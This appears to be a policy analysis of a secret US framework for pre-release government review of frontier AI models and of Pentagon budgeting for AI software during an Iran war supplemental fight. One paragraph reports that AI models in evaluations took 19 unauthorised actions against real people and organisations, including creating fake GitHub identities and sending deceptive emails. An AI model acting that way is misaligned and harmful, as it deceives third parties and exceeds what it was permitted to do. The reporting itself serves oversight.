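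Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The effect is probably small, because American developers of open models get the same freedom and a closed model is delayed by at most a few weeks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

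### Open questions

In Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article of October 13, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed which models the framework covers and who has seen it among the matters still unresolved. The largest gaps are these:

- **The threshold.** It is classified, and companies want to know early whether a model they are building is likely to count.
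- **The trusted partners.** The White House has named none and published no criteria for choosing them. It was equally secretive about the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June.
- **Allied governments.** Axios could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and Conner asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with one.
- **A bad result.** If officials find a serious danger, the developer might add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead anyway. No public account describes what the government would do in the last case.

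Protect Democracy reads the order as giving the US government exclusive access for up to 30 days. On that reading, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models, would have to wait, although American officials would benefit from knowing its results before a release. In its July cybersecurity evaluations, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards.

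How the government is likely to respond to a bad result matters more than the rest of the procedure, because it determines how voluntary the scheme is. The closest precedent is the government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. A developer that gives officials early access to a model might therefore give them the evidence to stop its release, but staying out offers no known protection from the same controls.

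### Unclassified but unpublished

The order makes the tests and the threshold secret, but not the framework. The White House official conceded this to Axios and said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order doesn't require publication, but that remark is not a reason to withhold the framework. An administration can reasonably keep test questions secret, because a developer might train its model to answer them. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners or the steps that follow a review would not create that risk.

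Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

The secrecy follows a similar decision in June, when the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Outsiders therefore lost an official source of information on the models' abilities before officials wrote the rules for reviewing them.

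Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. On August 7 it asked the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury Department and the Commerce Department's export control bureau for the text, the participants' names, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the programme. It did not request the classified tests or threshold. The agencies produced nothing, and Protect Democracy sued all four on September 1.

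The group asked the court to hurry because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the records could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended. It also argued that the secrecy was bad for safety, citing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts of the attack within about six weeks. But researchers trying to prevent another attack could not find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure, or whether the safeguards they were designing would conflict with federal requirements.

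The White House had still not released the text on September 10, when CBS News returned to the subject in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A few days later the science office sent Protect Democracy 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, expected to agree soon on a timetable for further documents.

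The two sides reached an agreement in September, but it did not produce the framework. On October 30, the National Cyber Director's office told Protect Democracy in a letter that it would not hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026) reported in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* that the office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework and cited national security among its reasons.

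That reason would be hard to apply to the framework itself, because the act's main exemption for national security covers only properly classified information and a White House official has called the framework unclassified. Some of the 30 records may discuss the classified tests, and the exemption could cover those. The office could also rely on other exemptions, such as the one for internal deliberations, though that one generally protects drafts and advice better than a finished policy. No public version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December.

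### Objections from labs, advocates and Congress

The companies that read the framework in August can plan their tests and launch dates around it, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Many of the smaller companies would not have to submit anything, and their greater worry is access to other companies' models. A security start-up that cannot learn how to become a trusted partner may have to compete with one that received the best model weeks earlier.

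People with opposite views on regulation made similar complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants mandatory rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had doubted in June that the scheme would stay voluntary, now expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Both were criticising rules known only from leaks, so publishing the text would help both.

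The Center for American Progress reported that several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would have a civilian-led federal body oversee the most capable models. She told Fortune that this work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The June order gave roles to two civilian agencies, the Treasury and CISA, so civilian control alone would not bring openness. A law could require publication and give Congress the right to see the results regularly.

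Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress was mainly about licensing, but it also described abuses that secrecy would make easier. Officials could privately demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. They could also hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect either because they would have no published rule to compare the decision with. Conner wanted Congress to hold hearings on the framework and on the government's handling of Mythos and GPT-5.6.

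### Proposals for outside assessment

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), the most detailed plan for reform, would keep the tests classified. Liu objected that the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. However, the NSA shares the work of writing the standard with the Treasury and CISA.

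Liu proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres do research for the government under long-term agreements. They include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already runs the reporting platform used by Gold Eagle. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend financially on the developers they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when FedRAMP approves cloud services.

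This would give the government a second opinion without exposing the tests. But the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because the Pentagon pays for much of their work and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. An assessor would also need time. Liu considered this manageable, but even one week would use up nearly a quarter of the 30-day limit on the review.

Her second proposal was that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A company that runs part of the electricity grid, for instance, could qualify because an attack on it would affect millions of people. This looks like the easier reform, since publishing the criteria would not reveal how officials test a model. It would also make favouritism easier to spot, because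 unsuccessful applicants could compare themselves with the organisations chosen.

### No publicly identified reviews since August

No developer or agency seems to have named a model that has gone through the finished framework. The known cases predate it. Officials examined the Anthropic and OpenAI models in June and July, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Protect Democracy stated in its September complaint that new models were "moving through the secret review process now", but did not name any.

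Some models have probably been reviewed under the framework, because the leading developers took part in the August meeting and have since released new models. The framework was supposed to include confidentiality terms, which may explain why nobody has announced a review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long reviews take in practice, or whether one has led a developer to change or delay a model.

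### The September order and the company accord

On September 29 Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which the White House described as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so the new usage could cause confusion if, for example, an agency applies the term to an ordinary program that sorts forms.

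A change of vocabulary does not revoke or amend the June order, so officials still have the same tasks and the framework still depends on a developer's consent.

The same day, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signing followed a White House meeting whose guests included Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

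The June framework gives officials a look at a model shortly before release. The accord extends the administration's voluntary approach to how a company supervises itself the rest of the time, which the framework barely covers. Good internal controls might have stopped OpenAI's test models from reaching Hugging Face. But a company could keep every promise about audits and boards and still release a model without showing it to the government, so the accord does not replace the framework. There is also no sign that the administration meant it to. A month later the National Cyber Director's office was still refusing to release the framework's records, and its letter did not indicate publicly that the policy had lapsed.

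### The October task force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as another leader, and *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) lists four leaders. Trump said the group would coordinate federal work on AI, but he did not describe its powers or any specific action it would take.

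The task force could eventually affect the framework, because several offices now share the reviews and a coordinator could give developers one place to get an answer. Clayton already coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The task force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is a much wider group than the one that saw the framework in August. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA remain responsible for the framework unless Trump formally reassigns it, because a social media post does not transfer duties assigned by an executive order.

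## The argument that the Pentagon lacked money for AI software

In NSPM-11 Trump told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but he could not give it new money to do so. On July 9, Lackey argued in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon was running short of the kind of money that pays for AI software at its military headquarters. Lackey is chief operating officer of Onebrief, whose AI-enabled planning software several combatant commands use. In the article he disclosed the company's commercial interest and wrote that he wanted the accounts refilled whether the orders went to Onebrief or its competitors.

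Lackey thought the strategy was sound and worried about paying for it. His argument has three premises:

- Commands buy most of their AI software with operations and maintenance money, which covers the military's running costs.
- The war with Iran, which began on February 28, had drained those accounts.
- The $87.6 billion supplemental that the White House requested on June 24 would ease the shortage but set aside nothing for AI software.

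He concluded that the services would probably spend any relief on training, flying and repairs, and that the June directives could stall before they had much effect. He wanted Congress to add a line for AI software to the request.

### Separate accounts and the September 30 deadline

The regular defence appropriation for 2026 came to $838.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. Congress divided it among accounts for pay, operations and maintenance, procurement, research and other purposes, and officials may spend each account only on its own purpose. They must also commit the money, usually by signing a contract, within a time limit that is normally one year for operations and maintenance, two for research and three for most procurement. After that, they can pay bills on existing contracts but cannot start new ones.

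The government's financial year ends on September 30, so most of the operating money for 2026 would lapse that day. In his Senate testimony on July 21, published as the Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026), Hegseth asked Congress to cancel and re-grant $1.2 billion for Iron Beam, an Israeli laser defence system. That money was also due to expire on September 30, and talks with Israel were still going on.

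Software fits these accounts badly. Writing a program normally counts as research, buying a finished one can count as procurement, and subscribing to one is a running cost. An AI supplier may do all three at once, because it keeps changing the product while people use it. The Pentagon created a dedicated software appropriation to deal with the problem, but Lackey described it as "a limited pilot" and wrote that commands still buy most of their working tools as a recurring service. He gave no figures, but the claim is believable because a company that sells the tools should know how its customers pay.

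Suppose a combatant command pays $5 million a year for planning software and its subscription ends in August. Its staff must pay for the renewal from the account that also covers exercises and travel. They cannot use money that Congress provided for missiles, even if some of it is unspent. If they renew before September 30, they can normally use 2026 money for a full year of service. If they wait, they need money from the 2027 budget, which Congress may not have passed, so the last weeks of the financial year matter a lot to software companies.

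Officials have some freedom to change a budget after Congress has passed it. Reprogramming means using money within an account for a different purpose, and larger changes need the agreement of congressional committees. Moving money between accounts is a transfer, which requires a law that allows it, usually up to a yearly limit. People often call both reprogramming. In apportionment, OMB releases an agency's money in portions, by quarter or by project. OMB can use this to speed up or slow down spending, but not to spend money meant for ships on software.

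### How much the war took from the operating accounts

The Pentagon's estimate of the Iran war's cost kept rising. According to Defense News (2026), Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller (chief financial officer), told a House committee on April 29 that the war had cost about $25 billion and that "most of that is in munitions". On May 12 he put the cost at $29 billion. He attributed the increase to newer estimates for repairing and replacing equipment and to the cost of keeping people in the region, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Breaking Defense's *Price tag for Iran war ticks up to $29B* (2026) noted that this figure left out damage to American bases. By July 21 Hegseth's estimate was $37.5 billion, according to MPR News' *Hegseth estimates Iran war has cost $37.5 billion* (2026).

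In June, CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimated that the war cost $34 billion to $42 billion. The military called the operation "Epic Fury." CSIS counted only what the Pentagon would not have spent without the war. The last column of the table below shows which accounts normally pay for each kind of cost.

| Cost | CSIS estimate ($ billion) | Usual account |
|---|---|---|
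| Munitions | 26.1 | Procurement |
| Damage to bases | 4.0 to 9.4 | Construction, some operations and maintenance |
| Lost and damaged equipment | 1.8 to 3.5 | Procurement; operations and maintenance for repairs |
| Fuel prices, security and overtime | 1.5 | Mostly operations and maintenance |
| More intensive operations | 0.75 | Operations and maintenance, pay |
| Sending forces and bringing them home | 0.17 | Mostly operations and maintenance |

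Lackey cited the Pentagon's and CSIS's totals as evidence that the war had drained the operating accounts, but most of the cost was for missiles, which the Pentagon buys with procurement money. The last three rows, which are mostly running costs, total only about $2.4 billion, though repairs would add to that. Hurst's figures also support this. He told Congress that repair and replacement made up about $24 billion of the $29 billion, NOTUS reported, which left about $5 billion for everything else.

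CSIS's figure for operations is low because the budget already covered much of what the forces did. Without a war, the crew of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln would still have drawn pay and the ship would still have used fuel, so CSIS counted only the extra flights, the longer time at sea and benefits such as danger pay. Using a rule of thumb from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, it assumed that operating costs rose by 10% during the 39 days of active combat. The true figure could be much higher, but it would have to be many times higher to rival the cost of the missiles.

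Still, the operating accounts were short. CSIS reported that defence officials expected to run low on operating funds later in the summer unless Congress covered the war's costs. Lackey cited Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, who said that his budget had not allowed for the war and that the Navy was already cutting exercises, flight hours and instruction for recruits. A shortfall of even a few billion dollars can cause cuts like these late in the year. Salaries and existing contracts take up much of an operating budget, so the cuts fall on whatever commanders can still postpone, including new software.

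The war was probably not the only cause. Hegseth's testimony included $15.1 billion for operating costs, pay, and shortfalls in training and readiness, about six times what CSIS's figures imply for the war's running costs. Other missions may account for part of the difference. CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026) suggested that the request also covered two other operations, Southern Spear and Absolute Resolve. It described a separate $4.3 billion reprogramming request, mostly for Army personnel and operations, and attributed it to growth in the number of soldiers rather than to the war.

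The reason the account is empty makes no difference to a company waiting for an order, but it matters to Congress, because covering the cost of the war would not by itself close a gap that comes partly from a larger army.

### What the White House requested on June 24

A supplemental adds money to a year whose budget Congress has already passed. OMB's director, Russell Vought, requested this one, for $87.6 billion, in a letter to the Speaker of the House. The Pentagon would get $67.1 billion (Office of Management and Budget, 2026) and farmers would get $11.1 billion. The rest included money for the Ebola outbreak in Central Africa and $1 billion towards rebuilding Penn Station in New York.

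The Pentagon's share had ten lines. CSIS estimated how much of each was a cost of the Iran war, using Vought's statement to Congress that the war had cost about $30 billion. CSIS gave no separate figure for operational costs in its discussion, so the figure below is that total minus its other estimates.

| Line | Request ($ billion) | War's share, estimated ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 21.0 | 7.6 |
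| Operational costs | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Other classified programmes | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Cybersecurity and autonomy | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Tracking aircraft from space, and a satellite data network | 4.0 | 0 |
| Drones | 2.4 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Fuel | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Administration priorities | 1.2 | 0 |
| National Guard support | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Lackey mentioned munitions, operational costs, and cybersecurity and autonomy, which together come to $43.4 billion. The other seven lines total $23.7 billion. Just over half of that is for secret programmes, which could include AI. The $4 billion for space projects was for two programmes that the Pentagon had planned to fund through a future spending bill, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026). The request was therefore partly a way to pay for new technology that had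 little to do with Iran.

In July, Hegseth testified that the operational costs consisted of $15.1 billion for operations, pay and training, $2 billion to replace lost or damaged equipment, and $0.2 billion for a base on Diego Garcia. Since pay has its own account, less than $15.1 billion would have gone to operations and maintenance. He also listed $1.7 billion to increase the number of military personnel, the same amount as the "readiness" line that CSIS had taken to be the cost of sending units to the Middle East. The war's share may therefore be somewhat smaller than CSIS thought.

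Lackey was right that no line mentions AI software. The closest item in Hegseth's testimony is "advanced computing", part of an $11.6 billion group that also includes drones, satellites and cyber defence. The term could mean the data centres and chips that run AI models, but it doesn't sound like software subscriptions for headquarters staff.

However, the missing line is weak evidence that the White House had left AI software out, because the Pentagon's part of the request had almost no detail. Vought described a $5.1 billion Pentagon item only as "Cybersecurity and Autonomy", while he explained that $300 million for another agency would repair or replace elevators and similar equipment in more than 45 federal buildings. The munitions line did not name any missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) says it was unclear whether the Pentagon was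 also asking for some of the same things in its 2027 budget.

### AI money in other accounts

Hegseth had planned to pay for the January strategy with more than operating money. In the Department of War memorandum of January 9, he named three sources: existing AI programmes in the armed services and other parts of the Pentagon, the One Big Beautiful Bill, and a "Joint Acceleration Reserve". He described the reserve as more flexibility over a "budget withhold", which usually means money that leaders hold back from the services to direct later. He gave no amounts and no total cost for the strategy.

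The amounts from the One Big Beautiful Bill are public. Congress passed it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by a simple majority, and gave the Pentagon $152.3 billion outside the regular budget. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* divides the money among 260 items, including these for AI:

- $450 million for AI and autonomy in naval shipbuilding;
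- $250 million for the Pentagon's "artificial intelligence ecosystem", of which $123 million is for GenAI.mil and $127 million for trials of AI agents;
- $250 million for AI at Cyber Command;
- $200 million for AI and automation to help the Pentagon pass an audit;
- $145 million for AI in attack drones and naval systems, although the plan describes the work as radios and combat systems for uncrewed boats;
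- $124 million for testing AI, including $12.2 million for software licences and support.

These items add up to about $1.4 billion, or just under 1% of the reconciliation money. Other items may include AI without mentioning it. The Defense Innovation Unit, for example, has $2 billion to expand the military's use of commercial technology, but the details are secret.

Lackey did not mention that the plan also gives $400 million to the "expansion of advanced command-and-control tools to combatant commands and military departments". That nearly describes Onebrief's market. The details of this item are also secret, so the money may be for networks and equipment instead of planning software, and the Pentagon may already have promised it to other suppliers by July. But anyone arguing that commands had no money for such tools needs to explain why this item would not help.

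The regular research and procurement accounts had more money. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, including $1.2 billion for software, according to *Pentagon unveils $961.6 billion defense budget for 2026*. Congress does not always appropriate what the Pentagon requests, and most of this money was for drones and other vehicles. Still, the sum shows that the Pentagon looked mainly to its research and procurement accounts for new technology. The Congressional Budget Office's *DoD’s 2026 Budget Request* (2026) found the same pattern in the reconciliation money: most of what the Pentagon planned to use in 2026 was for developing and buying equipment.

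This pattern supports part of Lackey's case. A research account can pay for a trial of an AI agent at a headquarters, but if the trial succeeds, the command may need operating money to keep the agent running. An organisation that funds trials well but doesn't budget enough for running costs will have to drop a lot of promising software.

A gap in one account does not show that the whole strategy lacked funds. GenAI.mil, for example, had its own money. Much of the work in the June memorandum, such as writing contract terms and testing methods, needs staff time more than software. The secure computing facilities and test range are expensive, but they are largely separate from a command's subscriptions. Lackey's evidence supports only the conclusion that commands buying their own tools were likely to postpone some purchases in the summer of 2026. He did not estimate how much money they needed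 or name a command that had cancelled an order.

He also worried about defence technology firms. Investors have put a lot of money into them, he wrote, yet they receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract spending, and most depend on government contracts to repay those investors. A delay of several months could badly hurt a young company but do little harm to a command that can keep using its old tools. The Pentagon has some interest in keeping such suppliers in business, but Congress can't judge how much software the military needs by how badly a company needs an order.

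### Whether AI software needed its own line

Lackey acknowledged that supplementals rarely have narrow lines for software, and that AI tools might get a share of the operating money or of the $5.1 billion for cybersecurity and autonomy anyway. But he argued that money not designated for software would probably go to the training, flight hours and maintenance that Caudle had described, leaving command software "last in line". He thought the only way to guarantee funding was "to name its destination directly".

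Hegseth's testimony twelve days later made this fear look reasonable. He said the $15.1 billion was for operations, pay and shortfalls in training and readiness, and he did not mention software among its uses. The $4.3 billion reprogramming request was mostly for Army personnel and operations.

They may have been right to do so. A commander who cancels a pilot's flight hours to renew a software subscription could be making a poor trade, and a separate budget line would take that choice away. Lackey assumed that the software deserved protection from competing needs, but he offered no evidence of what commands lose without it. His strongest argument is that the president had ordered faster adoption. If Trump and Hegseth were serious about that order, it was odd to make the purchases depend on whatever money each command had left over.

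The AI software probably cost little compared with the rest of the request. The reconciliation plan's $250 million for GenAI.mil and AI agents equals about 1.5% of the $17.3 billion for operational costs. Congress could have reserved a similar amount for command software without much effect on training, so the Pentagon could also have found the money itself if it had considered the software urgent.

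The Center for American Progress (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the budget as a whole. It argued in a July 15 memo that the war's costs did not require an immediate supplemental, and that Congress should instead let the Pentagon transfer more of the money it already had. Transfers would have been faster than writing a new spending bill and would have helped an account that was running out of money. But they would have let the Pentagon choose the priorities, which Lackey wanted to avoid. Hegseth did ask for $6 billion in extra transfer authority, but he wanted it to move money among munitions programmes.

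Lackey preferred the supplemental because he saw no better bill coming. The administration had based parts of its 2027 plans on about $350 billion from another reconciliation bill, and leading Republican appropriators had already cast doubt on that bill. In case Congress did not act in time, he proposed two steps that the administration could take alone.

One option was for OMB to use apportionment to direct some of the $152 billion in reconciliation money to AI software. In June, when CSIS considered using the same money for the war, it noted that the law contains no authority to transfer it, so moving it to a new purpose would take another act of Congress. OMB therefore could not have spent the $5.4 billion for two destroyers on planning software, but it could have released money for the existing AI items sooner. Breaking Defense's *Reconciliation revealed* (2026) explained that the law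 did not tie all the money to specific weapons, so the Pentagon also had some discretion within the broader items. The $400 million for command tools would have been the natural place to start.

Lackey wanted officials to redirect this money before September 30, but the Pentagon can legally commit the reconciliation money until September 30, 2029. The Pentagon had first planned to spend $113 billion of it in 2026. It later decided to spend all of it that year, but wrote in its plan that it would do so only where this did not reduce "effectiveness". A command that missed the September date could still have received reconciliation money in October, but it would have lost any unused money in its ordinary operating account.

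His other proposal, to reprogram money from the regular 2026 budget into the accounts that pay for commercial software licences, was legally simpler, within the limits that Congress sets. Some programmes had money to spare, at least for the moment. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, complained to DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had yet to spend tens of billions of dollars from its last appropriation. But much of that was for military investment, including aid to Ukraine, and the Pentagon would have had to persuade the committees that planning software was a better use for it.

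## What Congress and the Pentagon did about the money

Congress had not passed the supplemental by December 8, 2026, so it had not added the line for AI software that Lackey wanted. The Pentagon ended its fiscal year on September 30 without any of the $67.1 billion the White House had requested for it. By December, Congress was negotiating a different deal that would give the Pentagon money for munitions and give Democrats limits on the war with Iran.

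### How the supplemental stalled

At a closed hearing on July 1, members of the House subcommittee on defence spending asked for more detail about the request, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senators pressed Pentagon leaders to explain why a war request included items unrelated to the war (Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators Press On Supplemental's Requests Beyond Iran Scope*). Democrats opposed paying for an unpopular war. They also questioned why the Pentagon needed more money while it still had uncommitted funds from the 2025 reconciliation law, as CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* explained.

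An ordinary spending bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass the request alone. They turned to reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Before they can write a reconciliation bill, both chambers must adopt an outline called a budget resolution. The House adopted a $95 billion resolution on July 22 by 216 votes to 214, with every Democrat opposed, according to ABC7 Chicago's *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026). The resolution set aside $60 billion for defence, $13 billion for intelligence, $12 billion for farmers and $10 billion for stricter voter identification.

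The resolution provided no money by itself, and the Senate was already resisting it that day (Semafor's *Trump nears war funding crisis as congressional Republicans splinter* (2026)). In August senators put off voting on their own version until after the summer recess. Some wanted more than $60 billion for defence, while others disliked the voter identification measures or feared the effect on the midterm elections. By early September Breaking Defense's *What options does the Pentagon have* reported "no hope for a near-term defense supplemental", because Congress was leaving Washington until after the November election.

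The White House gave little public detail about the $5.1 billion for cybersecurity and autonomy. Forecast International, a defence market research firm, noted in *Iran War Supplemental Deepens FY27 Budget Uncertainty* (2026) that the request did not assign the money to individual budget lines, and thought it was probably for new technology rather than the cost of the war. Hegseth did not break the sum down in July either, so it is unclear how much AI software it would have bought, if any.

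### The search for operating money

Lackey had wanted the administration to direct reconciliation money and reprogrammed funds to AI software before September 30. But the options former officials described in September were mostly ways to cover ordinary operating costs.

In July, four current and former officials said the Pentagon was already limiting training and maintenance, and some important funds were within weeks of running out (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Pentagon, sinking billions into Iran, is quickly running short on cash* (2026)). A former senior defence official told Breaking Defense that anyone still managing the problem was "probably screwed". The site attributed the shortage to the war, National Guard deployments at home, fuel prices and more troops than the budget allowed for. The Department of Homeland Security had also not fully repaid the Pentagon for its work on the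 border.

During the search for funding, Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, accused the Pentagon of a "secretive attempt to siphon" billions of dollars from the National Institutes of Health. The institutes described the proposal as a collaboration on medical technology, and the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cole, said that no money had been transferred.

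### Reconciliation money

The former official suggested that the Pentagon could pay the bills by moving procurement money into its operating accounts and replacing it from the $152 billion in reconciliation money. The Pentagon had done something comparable in 2020, when it diverted $3.8 billion to the wall on the southern border.

This would have done little for AI software, because the money would have entered the same operating accounts where Lackey expected software to lose out to training and repairs. The Pentagon would also eventually have had to cut something else. Elaine McCusker, who was acting comptroller during Trump's first term, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon was close to its yearly limit on transfers between accounts. That would have restricted the first half of the swap.

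It is unclear whether officials tried the swap, or whether OMB released money for the existing AI items sooner, as Lackey had suggested. They had reason to hurry because, according to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon would lose about 8.3% of the reconciliation funds if it did not put them under contract in 2026. If that cut applied to the whole $400 million item for command-and-control tools, the item would lose about $33 million. Lackey's September deadline therefore mattered more than the money's 2029 expiry date suggests.

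### Reprogramming

The Pentagon's known reprogramming request, made in early July for $4.3 billion, was mainly for personnel and operations, not software. Appropriators did not answer when Breaking Defense asked whether they had approved it. McCusker said such requests would help with immediate cash problems, particularly in the military pay account, but that the Pentagon would later have to refill the accounts it drew from.

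Officials can make many changes within the operating accounts without asking Congress, such as canceling a training exercise and spending the money on something else. General Kevin Schneider, who commands US air forces in the Pacific, warned in July that the military was reviewing its exercise schedule. A command could have paid for planning software this way if its leaders had put it ahead of their other needs.

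The former official's advice suggests that many would have done the opposite. The official said one way to save cash was to put off buying things that operating money normally pays for and hope that more money would come later. Command software is one of those things, though the official did not mention it and was describing an option, not a decision. The advice is still close to what Lackey had predicted two months earlier, and the official was not arguing for software spending.

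### Whether AI contracts dried up

Lackey feared that the financial year would close "without meaningful new awards" in AI and commercial technology because operating money had run out. The budget documents and the reports on the shortage show that money was tight, but they do not provide a list of the contracts signed from July to September, with their amounts and the accounts that paid for them. Fully testing whether this happened would require such a list.

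The Pentagon announced the agreements with eight AI companies in May, so they do not answer the question. Even a large contract signed in September might not contradict Lackey's explanation. The Pentagon had $123 million in reconciliation money for GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, and could have spent it while a combatant command could not renew its own planning software. A command might also have bought nothing because a product lacked security approval or its staff did not want it.

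A complete halt in AI contracts seems unlikely. The reconciliation plan included about $1.4 billion in items labelled as AI, and the Pentagon intended to commit as much of the whole fund as it sensibly could in 2026. Delays at individual commands are much more plausible, because the commands relied on accounts that officials were trying to protect for other purposes.

### The 2027 request

The administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027 and wanted $350 billion of it to come through reconciliation. According to CSIS, OMB's documents presented this as a way to fund Republican priorities without matching increases for domestic programmes. The bill carrying that money would have been the third reconciliation bill in two years. The first was the One Big Beautiful Bill of July 2025, and the second, passed in June 2026, gave $70 billion to immigration enforcement and border security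 but nothing to defence.

About $103 billion of the $350 billion was for "next-generation technology and autonomy". That category includes AI, cheap autonomous weapons and defences against drones, but the CSIS figures do not separate software from hardware. The hardware share is probably much larger. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone accounted for $54.6 billion of the Pentagon's 2027 request, according to the Congressional Research Service. The size of the category is not evidence that the Pentagon planned to spend the money on software subscriptions, although a small part of it would pay for a large number of them.

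All the money in this category would go to defence-wide accounts, which Hegseth's office manages, rather than to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Hegseth could therefore have given commands more money for software, but they would have had to persuade his office to share it. CSIS noted that the public budget documents contained little information about how the office would use these accounts. Congress would have found it hard to check whether commands had received more money.

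The plan depended on Congress approving close to the full amount. Both chambers' draft budget resolutions included only $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of the request. If every category had shrunk in proportion, next-generation technology would have received less than $18 billion. It might have received much less, because Republicans also wanted to use the bill for most of the priorities in the supplemental. Even with the separate $13 billion for intelligence, the House's resolution provided only slightly more than the $67.1 billion the Pentagon had requested for 2026.

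### The bills for 2027

Congress was working on several bills at once. This is the furthest stage each had clearly reached by December 8:

| Measure | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Third reconciliation bill | Add money outside the regular budget | House adopted a budget resolution in July; Senate postponed its vote in August |
| Defence appropriations bill | Provide about $1.07 trillion for the year | House committee approved its bill in June; Senate committee drafted its own in November |
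| National Defense Authorization Act | Set policy and authorise spending, without providing the money | House passed its bill 216–212 in late July; Democrats blocked the Senate's in a 50–46 vote on July 14 |
| Stopgap funding bill | Continue regular 2026 funding | In force through December 11 |

Accounts of the appropriations bill conflict. McDaniel (2026) wrote in *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*, an NPR report, that the House passed more than $1 trillion for the Pentagon on July 22. CSIS, writing a month later, mentioned only committee approval of that bill. NPR may have meant the authorisation act, whose House version authorises $1.15 trillion.

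The reconciliation bill does not seem to have passed by early December. Democrats won control of the House in November, so Republicans can pass such a bill on their own only until the new Congress meets in January. Some Republicans had talked about a fourth bill after the elections, which would face the same deadline.

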